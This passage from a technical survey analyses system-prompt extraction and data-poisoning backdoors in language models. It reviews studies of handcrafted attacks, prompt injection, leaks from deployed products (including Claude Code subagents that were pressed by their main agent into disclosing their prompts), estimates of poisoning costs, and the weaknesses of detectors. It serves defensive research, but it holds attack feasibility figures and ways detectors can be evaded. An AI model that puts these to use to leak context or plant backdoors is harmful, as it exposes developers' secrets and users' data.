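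An attacker also needs the backdoor to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive it, although they caution that their post-training was less realistic than a commercial developer's. The extraction backdoor survived with 100 million poisoned tokens. A direct test would put the same numbers of copying chats (perhaps 250, 2,500 and 25,000) in the training data of models of several sizes, train each model on 20 tokens per parameter, and measure leakage before and after identical post-training.

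### Handcrafted requests within a model family

Models from different developers differ in much more than size, so the most useful comparisons are within a model family. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, attacked the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same corpus.

The researchers collected 961 prompts, including leaked instructions from customised versions of ChatGPT, descriptions of software functions, and role descriptions. They asked for the prompt openly in some requests and disguised their purpose in others. They counted how often a request recovered a run of consecutive tokens from the prompt, or a close match to the whole prompt.

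Among the Pythia models, leakage rose with size on all the measures Liang and colleagues plotted. On the larger models, concealed requests also recovered more on average than open ones, though the difference was smaller than in the paper's other experiments. Liang and colleagues think the difference was smaller because Pythia models have no special training in following instructions. The models also have no training in refusing requests, so the trend with size mainly reflects how well a model copies text when prompted.

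In a comparison of Llama-2-7B with the smaller Phi-1.5B, results varied more across prompts and requests for the larger model. An attacker who can try several wordings benefits from this variation. Suppose two models each leak half of a prompt on average, but one leaks between 45% and 55% depending on the wording and the other between 10% and 90%. The best wording would extract 55% of the prompt from the first model and 90% from the second, but a test that reports only averages would rate them as equally vulnerable.

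Liang and colleagues also looked for the source of the copying in the model's attention heads, components that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. They compared three successful extractions with three failures. In the successes, eight to ten heads strongly linked tokens in the prompt to their copies in the reply. The same heads were active for different prompts, which suggests that a model learns to copy during pretraining and that a suitable request activates this ability.

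If so, a backdoor's trigger might activate the same attention heads, and both attacks could work better on larger models. Six cases are too few to establish this, and the researchers didn't examine poisoned models.

In the 2023 benchmark, average recovery rose with size among the Llama-2-chat models but not among the Vicuna 1.3 models. From the 7B to the 13B version of Vicuna 1.5, recovery rose by almost 11 points on the 90% threshold but fell by about 11 points on the word-for-word test. Several of these models already had recovery rates close to 100%, so any effect of size would be hard to detect.

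Large commercial models can also leak their system prompts. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one handcrafted attack on GPT-4.1 succeeded for 80% of long system prompts and 68% of short ones. This result isn't evidence that susceptibility changes with size, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size and the study compares models from different families. Gemma-2B almost never leaked its retrieved documents in response to handcrafted requests, but its size may not be the reason, because its training also differed from that of the models tested alongside it.

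### Indirect evidence from prompt injection

Two further studies compared models of different sizes under prompt injection. Prompt injection, like handcrafted extraction, depends on the model following the attacker's text. But an injection attack usually aims to redirect the model to a different task, so a trend with model size in injection may not hold for extraction.

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, gave each model a web search tool and access to a company knowledge base containing a secret. Hidden text on a web page directed the model to look up the secret and send it to the attacker's server. The researchers tried each of 1,068 versions of the text once on every model. Success rates ranged from 0% to 72.4% and showed no clear correlation with size among models whose size is public.

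Four families appear in their results at two sizes, which allows a narrower comparison.

| Family | Smaller model | Success | Larger model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 32B | 8.2% | 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 | 109B | 14.8% | 402B | 10.1% |
| Hermes 4 | 70B | 6.0% | 405B | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss | 20B | 1.0% | 120B | 0.0% |

Only Qwen3 became more vulnerable with size, and that comparison is ambiguous because the 235B model comes from an updated release and uses only 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 32B model. Rall and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to their developers' safeguards. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to prioritize the developer's instructions over text from tools.

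Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, studied models that order search results by relevance. The attacker adds text to one document to make the model rank that document first. The text either replaces the model's task with an instruction to choose that document or redefines what counts as relevant. The table gives success rates when the model chose between two documents, one of which ended with the attacker's text.

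| Model | Replacing the task | Redefining relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable, but the trend depends on the model family and the attack. Replacing the task worked better on each larger Gemma-3 model, while Qwen3 was highly vulnerable at every size. Redefining relevance succeeded in 75.3% of attempts against the smallest Qwen3 model but 3.3% against the next size up, 1.7B. Testing only those two models would have suggested that larger models are less vulnerable.

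Injections fail against some small models because those models rank documents poorly. On a scale of ranking quality from 0 to 1, Gemma-3-1B scored 0.23 without an attack, well below the 0.51 of an ordinary keyword search. Injected text had little effect because the model's ranking hardly responded to the documents in the first place. Flan-T5-Large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.66 without an attack, and injections succeeded only 3.2% of the time on average. The XL version, with three billion parameters, was equally resistant. Architecture had a much larger effect than size here, and Yin and colleagues attribute the Flan-T5 models' resistance mainly to an architecture that reads the whole input in both directions before writing.

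### Size and the amount of training

Developers usually train larger models on more text, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens. That is about 166 tokens per parameter for the 604M model and 14 for the 7B one. They say this roughly follows the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but it does so only for a model of about five billion parameters. Souly and colleagues criticise the design as unrealistic for this reason.

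The number of training tokens per parameter also varies widely among the Pythia models and among those of Bordt and Pawelczyk, whose extraction backdoor worked at 179M parameters and above. In each case, the smallest models were trained on the most tokens for their size.

| Models | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest model | Tokens per parameter, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | 100 billion | 166 (604M) | 14 (7B) |
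| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 210 billion | 1,173 (179M) | 78 (2.7B) |
| Pythia, attacked by Liang and colleagues | About 300 billion | 4,286 (70M) | 25 (12B) |
| Souly and colleagues, main runs | 12 to 260 billion | 20 (600M) | 20 (13B) |

All five models in the leakage experiment were trained on the same number of tokens, including the same 100 million poisoned tokens, so the larger ones cannot have leaked more simply because they received more poison. Had they been trained on 20 tokens per parameter at the same 0.1% poisoning rate, the 604M model would have seen about 12 million poisoned tokens and the 7B model 140 million.

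The disadvantage is that the experiment doesn't match the way models grow in practice. Let L(N, D) be the leakage from a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. The experiment compares L(7B, 100B) with L(604M, 100B). A developer who follows the usual ratio would produce the difference L(7B, 140B) − L(604M, 12B), which equals the experiment's difference plus

[L(7B, 140B) − L(7B, 100B)] + [L(604M, 100B) − L(604M, 12B)].

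Each bracket is the effect of additional training on a model of fixed size. For a handcrafted request, both brackets are probably positive, because a better-trained model follows instructions better. Leakage would then grow faster with size in practice than in the experiment. For a backdoor, the sign is uncertain, because a longer run at the same poisoning rate adds both poison and clean text. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data after the poison ended, but in an ordinary run the model continues to see poison.

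### Instruction-following and refusal training

Among models that companies have released, size also goes along with differences in post-training. A handcrafted request succeeds if the model can carry it out and doesn't refuse, so

Pr(leak) = Pr(able) × Pr(complies, if able).

A model's ability to carry out an extraction request usually improves with size, but its compliance depends largely on how the developer trained it to treat such requests. Suppose a small model is able to carry out a request half the time and complies in 90% of those cases, which gives a leakage rate of 45%. A larger model that is able 95% of the time would leak at a rate of 86% with the same compliance, but only 38% if refusal training had reduced compliance to 40%. Larger models may therefore leak more or less than smaller ones, depending on how the developer trained them.

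Differences in safeguards may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Pythia models have no refusal training, and they leak more as they get larger and more capable. The agents that Rall and colleagues tested had safeguards that differed by company, and their leakage showed no overall trend with size.

Refusal training may protect less against a backdoor than against handcrafted requests, since a trigger doesn't have to look like a request. If developers give larger models more refusal training, handcrafted requests could become less effective while the backdoor works as well as before. Poisoning would then appear to gain an advantage with model size, even though the backdoor itself had not become stronger.

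### Why the gap between two attacks can widen

Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer that larger models are more prone to extraction from the fact that the backdoor overtook the handcrafted attack as models grew. Let B(N) be the leakage from a poisoned model of size N when given the trigger, and H(N) the leakage from a clean model under the handcrafted attack. The gap is B(N) − H(N), and from a small model to a large one it changes by

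[B(large) − B(small)] − [H(large) − H(small)].

A positive result can come from a stronger backdoor, a weaker handcrafted attack, or both. In the invented example below, the backdoor leaks 40% from the small model and the handcrafted attack leaks 42%, so the gap is −2 points. At the larger size, the gap is 15 points in all four cases.

| What changes with size | Backdoor, large model | Handcrafted attack, large model | Gap |
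|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor improves | 57% | 42% | +15 |
| The handcrafted attack gets worse | 40% | 25% | +15 |
| Both improve, the backdoor more | 80% | 65% | +15 |
| Both get worse, the handcrafted attack more | 35% | 20% | +15 |

Only the first and third cases support the claim that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In the second, the backdoor is no more dangerous than in the smaller model. In the fourth, the larger model is less vulnerable to both attacks, even though poisoning has gained an advantage over handcrafted attacks.

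Other results from the leakage experiment make the second and fourth cases less likely. Accuracy on general tests rose slightly with size, and none of the post-training was meant to keep prompts private, so there is no obvious reason for the handcrafted attack to have become weaker. If it improved with general ability, the backdoor must have improved faster to overtake it. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions does not reliably predict whether a model will obey an unusual request, and only the leakage scores for each attack can show which case is correct.

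Whether the gap between two attacks appears to widen with model size also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a handcrafted attack recovers 50% of the prompt from a small model and 60% from a large one, while a backdoor recovers 90% and 95%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 35, because the backdoor has little room left to improve. But the share the backdoor misses halves, from 10% to 5%, while the share the handcrafted attack misses falls by only a fifth, from 50% to 40%.

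## What has been observed in deployed systems

Most experiments on data poisoning and handcrafted attacks use models or prompts that the researchers control. People who extract prompts from commercial products with handcrafted attacks often post them online, so there are many to examine, although much of the text is hard to verify. Most of the evidence on poisoning commercial models concerns whether an attacker could get text into a training corpus.

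### Leaks from commercial products

Public collections of leaked prompts, such as the three on GitHub that Li and colleagues used, suggest that commercial prompts leak regularly. They can't show how often attempts succeed, because few people post failed attempts.

A company's reaction sometimes confirms that a leaked text is genuine. In February 2025, for example, xAI removed a leaked instruction about Musk and Trump from Grok's system prompt. But xAI had not protected that prompt, so the episode is weak evidence about how hard extraction is.

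*Just Ask* describes a more complicated leak, from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The main agent passes parts of a job to four subagents, each with its own system prompt. The main agent disclosed its prompt as soon as the researchers asked. The subagents refused at first, but disclosed theirs after the researchers told the main agent to use extraction techniques on them. The five prompts total 6,973 tokens, though the paper's introduction gives that figure for the main agent's prompt alone, which the results list as 1,707 tokens. One rule in the leaked prompts forbids the subagent that explores files from creating, changing or deleting them.

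The researchers compared the prompt they extracted from Claude Code's exploring subagent with a copy that others had obtained by taking apart the software package. The two scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, which suggests that the extraction was accurate. The copy also shows that a determined user could read the prompt without persuading the model to reveal it. The paper reports no response from Anthropic.

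Deployed products have leaked retrieved documents too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of security threats to generative AI, lists two examples. An attack on Slack AI, an assistant built into the workplace chat service, extracted data from private channels. A flaw called EchoLeak let attackers take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. Both attacks used prompt injection through material that the assistant read. The review counts the Slack case as real-world exploitation. For EchoLeak, it cites the flaw's number in the public register of software flaws, which shows that the product was vulnerable but not that anyone lost data.

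### Forty-one extractions without an answer key

The broadest claim about deployed models also comes from *Just Ask*, which reports successful extraction from all 41 models it tested in January 2026. Its coding agent chooses among 28 techniques that the researchers designed by hand, half of them for a single message and half for longer conversations. It ranks each technique s by

score(s) = r̄ₛ + √2 × √(ln N / nₛ),

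where r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has used it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term favours techniques that the agent has neglected. With 20 attempts per model and 28 techniques, the agent has little time to learn which ones work. It rarely needed to, since 85% of the models met the researchers' standard on the first attempt.

The number of conversational turns depended on the type of model.

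| Type of model | Models | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, available only through an interface | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open weights | 23 | 2.4 |
| Community fine-tunes | 6 | 1.3 |

The researchers attribute the difference to commercial investment in safety. They class eight of the 41 models as hardened, meaning that a single question was not enough to extract the system prompt.

They had no true prompts to score most of the extractions against, so they measured agreement between replies. A separate model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two replies, written sim, is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The consistency score is

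consistency = ½ × [sim(A₁, A₂) + sim(A, B)],

where A₁ and A₂ are replies obtained with the same technique, and A and B are replies obtained with different ones. An extraction succeeds if it scores at least 0.7. All 41 models met this threshold, but 37 would have met a threshold of 0.75, 30 a threshold of 0.80, and only 19 a threshold of 0.85.

The researchers claim "full or near-complete system prompt recovery" in the abstract, but their own grading doesn't support this. Of the 41 successful extractions, they rate one, from Grok, as verbatim and 12 (29%) as detailed descriptions with specific rules and priorities. They rate the other 28 (68%) as weak, containing little more than the model's identity and general commitments to be helpful, harmless and honest, almost all of which an outsider could have guessed.

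#### What agreement can miss

Suppose an attacker questions the rail company's ticket assistant in two different ways. Both times it replies that it helps passengers with tickets, tries to be accurate and refuses illegal requests. The replies agree closely, but the attacker has learned nothing about the refund policy or the note about the railcard.

Agreement between extractions doesn't establish that a hidden prompt exists. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Developers who use such a service normally write the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt, or only a short one added by the provider. When asked about its instructions, such a model can describe habits it acquired in training, and it may do so consistently.

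Some of the replies probably came from training. Eleven models named the wrong developer, which the researchers attribute to training data containing other models' output. Step3, made by StepFun, named DeepSeek as its developer under three techniques, OpenAI under another, and StepFun under only one. It still scored 0.770 for consistency and counted as a success.

The scores are also in doubt. The log for one model, MiniMax M2.1, records a single extraction, with a note that it needed no further validation, yet the results list scores for both kinds of agreement, which require more than one reply. According to a caption, the researchers recorded agreement within one technique for only two models, but the table below it gives a figure for all 41.

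#### Checks against the real text

In four cases, the researchers compared an extraction with a prompt they could obtain independently.

| Product | Source of the true prompt | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, exploring subagent | Software package taken apart by others | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool | Open source code | 0.872 |
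| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool | Open source code | 0.671 |

The Grok extraction included product details, such as where to send people who ask about the programming interface. A model is unlikely to produce such details consistently unless they are in its prompt or training data, so they are better evidence of a real extraction than general statements about honesty. However, Grok's prompt was easy to extract, and xAI had already published it. The open-source tools' prompts were also public, which made the extractions easy to check but meant there was little to keep secret. On Gemini CLI, a fixed set of handwritten requests from an earlier benchmark, Raccoon, scored 0.919, higher than the adaptive agent.

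The researchers also tested three closed products: Cursor's coding agent, Perplexity's Sonar and Copilot CLI. They report similarities to the true prompts of between 0.621 and 0.680, but identify a source for the true text only for the two open-source tools. They also argue that the extracted prompts have the expected structure, reporting that 91% include an order of priority among instructions. In their full results, however, they mark such an order for only 12 of the 41 models. Even if all five Claude Code prompts had one, the total would be 17 of 46, or 37%.

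Their main argument for using consistency as a substitute for similarity to the true prompt is that the two had a correlation of 0.94 in conversations where they knew the prompt. A high correlation means that the two scores rise and fall together, but consistency could still overstate accuracy. The correlation would be the same if every similarity score were 0.2 lower.

The researchers wrote the known prompts in the controlled tests using what the same models had disclosed in the first round, so a model could score well by ignoring the installed prompt and describing its usual behaviour. Running the test with no prompt installed would show how much of the similarity arises this way.

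Comparing replies helps an attacker reject extractions in which the model invents something new each time. To confirm an extraction, the attacker needs either the real text or specific details that the model is very unlikely to have produced from its training alone.

### Why silence about backdoors is weak evidence

Zhang, Rando and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues all planted their extraction backdoors in models they controlled. None of them documents a trigger that makes a commercial product leak its context. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset for any purpose, but their statement predates most current models.

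How much the lack of a known case should reassure anyone depends on how likely people would be to notice one. Let d be the probability that someone would have discovered and reported a backdoor by now if it existed. After hearing of no such report, a person should update the odds that the backdoor exists to

new odds = old odds × (1 − d).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains an extraction backdoor. If d is 0.9, the absence of reports lowers that estimate to about 1%, but if d is 0.05, it lowers it only to 9.5%.

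For a backdoor with an unusual trigger, d is probably small. There are 26^10, or about 140 trillion, possible strings of ten lower-case letters, so ordinary users and testers will almost never type the right one by accident. The attacker also has good reason to keep the trigger private. Even an extracted system prompt posted online would look the same whether the poster had obtained it with a trigger or a clever request.

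Some backdoors would be easier to notice than others. A backdoor triggered by length can activate during an ordinary long conversation, and the poisoned Gemma model that Peng and colleagues tested also leaked documents in response to some handcrafted requests. The absence of reports is therefore somewhat better evidence against these kinds of backdoors.

### Whether an attacker could reach the training data

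#### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Language-model developers usually get Wikipedia's text from the snapshots that the site publishes. The English edition takes one on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Its software visits articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach article i:

predicted time = t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, t₀,prev is the start of the previous one, and tᵢ,prev is when the software reached the article that time. An edit made just before the predicted time can enter the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverses it.

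The researchers made no edits themselves, but used snapshots and records of 18 months of real edits, in which about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. A malicious edit fails if it arrives after the software copies the article or if someone reverses it before then. Allowing for both, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would succeed with the best timing.

The estimate of 6.5% of Wikipedia therefore describes an attacker who tries to edit every article once. Someone who edits 1,000 articles could expect about 65 to enter the snapshot with the poison in place. To place 250 poisoned documents, the number that installed a gibberish backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues, an attacker would need about

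250 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits.

Carlini and colleagues caution that bans and edit-rate limits would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again after a reversal. Smaller language editions are often easier targets. Across the 35 other languages they studied, estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

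#### From Wikipedia to the whole corpus

From this 6.5%, Zhang, Rando and colleagues derived their figure of 0.27% for the share of the OLMo corpus that an attacker could poison through Wikipedia alone. Multiplying 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share actually gives 0.28%, a trivial difference. The units matter more. The earlier study estimated the share of Wikipedia *documents* that an attacker could alter, whereas their calculation treats it as a share of *tokens*. The two are equal only if poisoned articles are of average length and the attacker replaces all of their text. More generally,

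poisoned share of tokens ≈ 0.28% × r × s,

where r is the poisoned fraction of the text in each altered article, and s is the fraction of altered articles that survive the developer's filters. The published estimate sets both to 1. To reach the 0.1% used in the leakage experiment, r × s must be at least 0.36. An attacker who adds a short passage to each article, making up a tenth of its text, would reach at most 0.028%.

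In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the newer OLMo 3 models. This is far below the older paper's 4.3%, though part of the decrease may come from counting documents, since the older paper doesn't specify its unit. The same 6.5% of Wikipedia would then be about 0.0044% of the documents in the corpus. At that share, Wikipedia alone could not supply a 0.1% poisoning rate, but it could still supply a few hundred documents. It is unknown whether that would be enough to make a model leak its context.

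#### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues studied website comment sections, a less restricted source. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments in archived copies with short questions and answers favouring one company over another, and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 software. They posted nothing on live websites.

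Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the later filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. But most of the failures are pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. Among pages with comments, the success rate is about 4%, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough. This estimate assumes that every such page accepts the comment, and the researchers note that some sites have protections against automated posting that can't be seen in archived copies.

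These rates may not apply to extraction poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expected it to pass most filters, but some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison signal from examples of repeated instructions, the pattern an extraction backdoor has to learn. About two-thirds of the biased claims about companies survived rewriting.

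Poisoned data that reaches the training corpus also does not necessarily change the finished product. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the planted comparisons made a model with 1.3 billion parameters favour the attacker's choice 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Extraction backdoors may not weaken in the same way, because copying a prompt is a different behaviour from preferring a company, and the extraction backdoor in the earlier experiment survived post-training.

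### Tampered models and datasets

Attackers can also use public repositories, because many developers start from a model or dataset that somebody else has uploaded. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite nullifAI, an incident involving malicious model files on Hugging Face, a large model repository. The files were in pickle, a format that can run commands when someone opens the file. The danger came from code hidden in the files, not from anything the model had learned, so nullifAI was malicious software rather than a backdoor in the sense used here. Such code might still read system prompts and documents directly if it ran on a company's server.

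The review also reports that modified versions of open models, with their safety training removed, circulate in underground communities. People seek them out because they comply with requests that the originals would refuse. This shows that people use altered models, but not that any of these models contains a secret trigger.

Datasets can also change after publication. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images hosted there. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of several popular datasets. They bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

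The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In one collection of 3.3 million images, they found a single domain that had changed hands, and it now served advertisements from a company that resells domain names. In LAION-400M, a much larger collection, over 170 million images had changed since its release. The researchers sampled a few thousand of the affected domains and found none that appeared malicious. Comparing the data with an earlier record can expose tampering without knowledge of a trigger, but only if someone has kept that record.

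## How defences fare against each kind of attack

Few developers have an earlier record of their data to compare against, but they can still intervene when they choose the training data, after training, when they write the system prompt, when a query arrives, and before a reply goes out. Filtering data and searching a model for triggers help only against poisoning. Measures at the last three points could in principle stop both kinds of attack, although most researchers have tested them against only one.

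### Filtering the training data

Developers usually filter pretraining text for toxicity and poor quality, such as pages of garbled characters. A quality filter might catch the random tokens in poison for a gibberish backdoor. Extraction poison contains only an ordinary question, a short trigger and a copy of the question, so it is not toxic, and only the trigger might be garbled.

The copy can even make the document look cleaner. Some quality filters measure how much each token surprises a small language model, in bits. Suppose ordinary text averages 3 bits per token, a five-token trigger costs 15 bits per token, and copied text costs 0.1. A 50-token question followed by the trigger and the copy averages

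(50 × 3 + 5 × 15 + 50 × 0.1) ÷ 105 ≈ 2.2 bits,

which is less than ordinary text.

A filter on training data could flag conversations in which a reply repeats the message before it. It would also flag harmless text, such as forum replies that quote a question, and would miss poisoned examples that teach a model to paraphrase or encode its context.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues did not test filters on their extraction poison. The closest measurement comes from Graf and colleagues, who found that rewriting web text removes the signal from examples of repeated instructions. Wen and colleagues argue that inspecting the data would largely miss their length-triggered poison because the attack needs so few examples, but they did not test this either. Their prompt-leaking examples might be easier to find than they suggest, since each reply restates the system message above it.

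One experiment tested whether clean data can counteract the poison, by adding 100 correctly labelled examples that met the trigger's length condition to the training set for a classification backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but stayed at 95% when the trigger was any length above a threshold. A developer could add such examples deliberately, but only after guessing that length might be a trigger.

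### Cleaning and searching the trained model

The simplest defence for a suspect model is to fine-tune it on clean data. In the study by Wen and colleagues, this reduced system prompt leakage to about 40%. The backdoor that Zhang, Rando and colleagues inserted during pretraining survived two stages of clean post-training. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found in tests that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks made at another, and that the results also depended on the model's architecture and safety training.

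Deleting parts of the model is no more dependable. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention heads from models with a backdoor that suppresses refusals. This cut the backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that makes replies hostile was harder to remove without damaging the model. After the researchers deleted 90% of the model, this backdoor succeeded more often than before.

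#### Looking for the trigger

A developer who finds a trigger knows that the model is unsafe to use, even if they cannot repair it. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, uses models' tendency to memorise training text. It samples text from the suspect model, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

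Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance (0.8^13) of passing all 13. An extraction backdoor also has no fixed output, because its reply changes with the hidden text. The scanner did less well on a backdoor with more varied output, which inserts security flaws into code. It recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

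Sampling may also fail when the trigger is a topic rather than a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search on about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with one to 70 billion parameters. None of the backdoors leaks prompts. The searcher has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model. The program inserts about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears.

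The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A real search would do worse, because the researchers included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Testing 24,000 candidates already requires about 3.6 million replies per model, and trying every pair of the same tokens would raise the number of candidates to 576 million.

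The other difficulty is false triggers, which suppress refusals even though no one planted them. On one backdoored Llama model, the median harmless candidate suppressed refusals 53% of the time. On a Qwen model, so many candidates suppressed refusals that the real trigger ranked 345th. Three gradient-based searches, which build a trigger token by token, never found the planted trigger and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

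To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal representation of a behaviour, B, depends on its parameters θ and input x together. They take

σ₁ = the largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) ÷ σ₁(without c).

A planted trigger bypasses the usual refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops sharply. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most false triggers and kept nearly all real ones.

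Adapting this to extraction would require an internal measure of copying in place of refusal. False triggers would remain a problem, because some strings make even a clean model reveal its prompt. Hui and colleagues found many such strings by gradient search. A similar search on a poisoned model could return one of them instead of the trigger.

A length trigger contains no string for a scanner to find. Wen and colleagues tested their length-triggered models with BAIT, a scanner that looks for suspicious outputs instead of triggers. It flagged none of these models and none of the clean ones. These were classification backdoors, so the result may not apply to backdoors that leak prompts.

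### Screening incoming queries

A query detector can stop a handcrafted request before the model reads it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AdvGuard, which also looks for attacks spread over many queries. Its first stage is a small language model, trained on known extraction requests, that scores each query from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.8.

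The later stages examine the whole session. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one, provided that the two are similar enough, so repeated rewordings of one request grow into a cluster. Each cluster scores

s = sum of the similarities along its links.

A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high scores. A neural network then examines the pattern of links, because someone who repeatedly edits an essay also produces a large cluster. If the network classifies a cluster as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

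Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four extraction tools with ordinary questions from five public datasets, using one extraction query for every nine ordinary questions. They compared AdvGuard with two existing detectors, which they did not retrain. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the five datasets.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught: requests from the 2023 benchmark | 95–97% | 92–96% | 91–100% |
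| Caught: PromptFuzz, random variations | 91–95% | 93–95% | 93–100% |
| Caught: LeakAgent, written by a trained agent | 35% | 71–72% | 94–100% |
| Caught: PLeak, optimised requests | 57% | 77–78% | 94–99% |
| Ordinary queries wrongly flagged | 3–13% | 1–7% | 0–3% |

On two of the five datasets, AdvGuard caught fewer of the requests from the 2023 benchmark than Prompt Guard did, but it did better on requests generated by a program. When the researchers left one family of attacks out of training and tested on it, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of those queries on average.

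In a further test, they mixed attack queries into three collections of multi-turn conversations. AdvGuard caught every attack query and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of ordinary ones. But the later stages start only when a cluster contains 30 queries. Until then the first stage works alone, and on the same conversations it caught only 69% of attack queries. (In a separate test with other datasets, it caught at least 95%.) If the detector misses each request independently with probability 0.31, at least one of five gets through with probability

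1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84.

In 2023, five handwritten requests recovered most prompts in a development set, so an attacker may finish long before the thirtieth query. An attacker can also spread queries across several accounts, a case that Nayan and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can block far more ordinary queries than attacks. Suppose one query in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector blocks every attack but also 3.4% of ordinary queries. Out of 100,000 queries, it would block 100 attacks and about 3,400 ordinary queries, so only about 3% of the blocked queries would be attacks.

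#### Queries that carry a trigger

Query detectors learn to recognise extraction requests that mention instructions, ask for repetition or try to override a rule. A backdoor query doesn't need to do any of these, because its trigger can be a word added to an ordinary question, or the question's length. It can also work on the first attempt, leaving no cluster of attempts to detect. If triggered queries read like ordinary ones, a detector flags both at the same rate, so one with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 1% of triggered queries. Nayan and colleagues do not study training-time attacks.

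The data-stealing assistant built by Zhang and Pei uses common words from the user's field as triggers, and even a single trigger word set it off on only about 1% of unrelated questions. Blocking those words would stop people from asking about the subject the assistant was built for. A rare trigger string is easier to notice, and some defences, such as ONION, delete words that seem out of place in a query.

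Wen and colleagues tested ONION on their length-triggered classification backdoor. Even at ONION's most aggressive setting, the backdoor succeeded 90.5% of the time. The small reduction came from shortening some inputs below the length threshold, not from removing a trigger.

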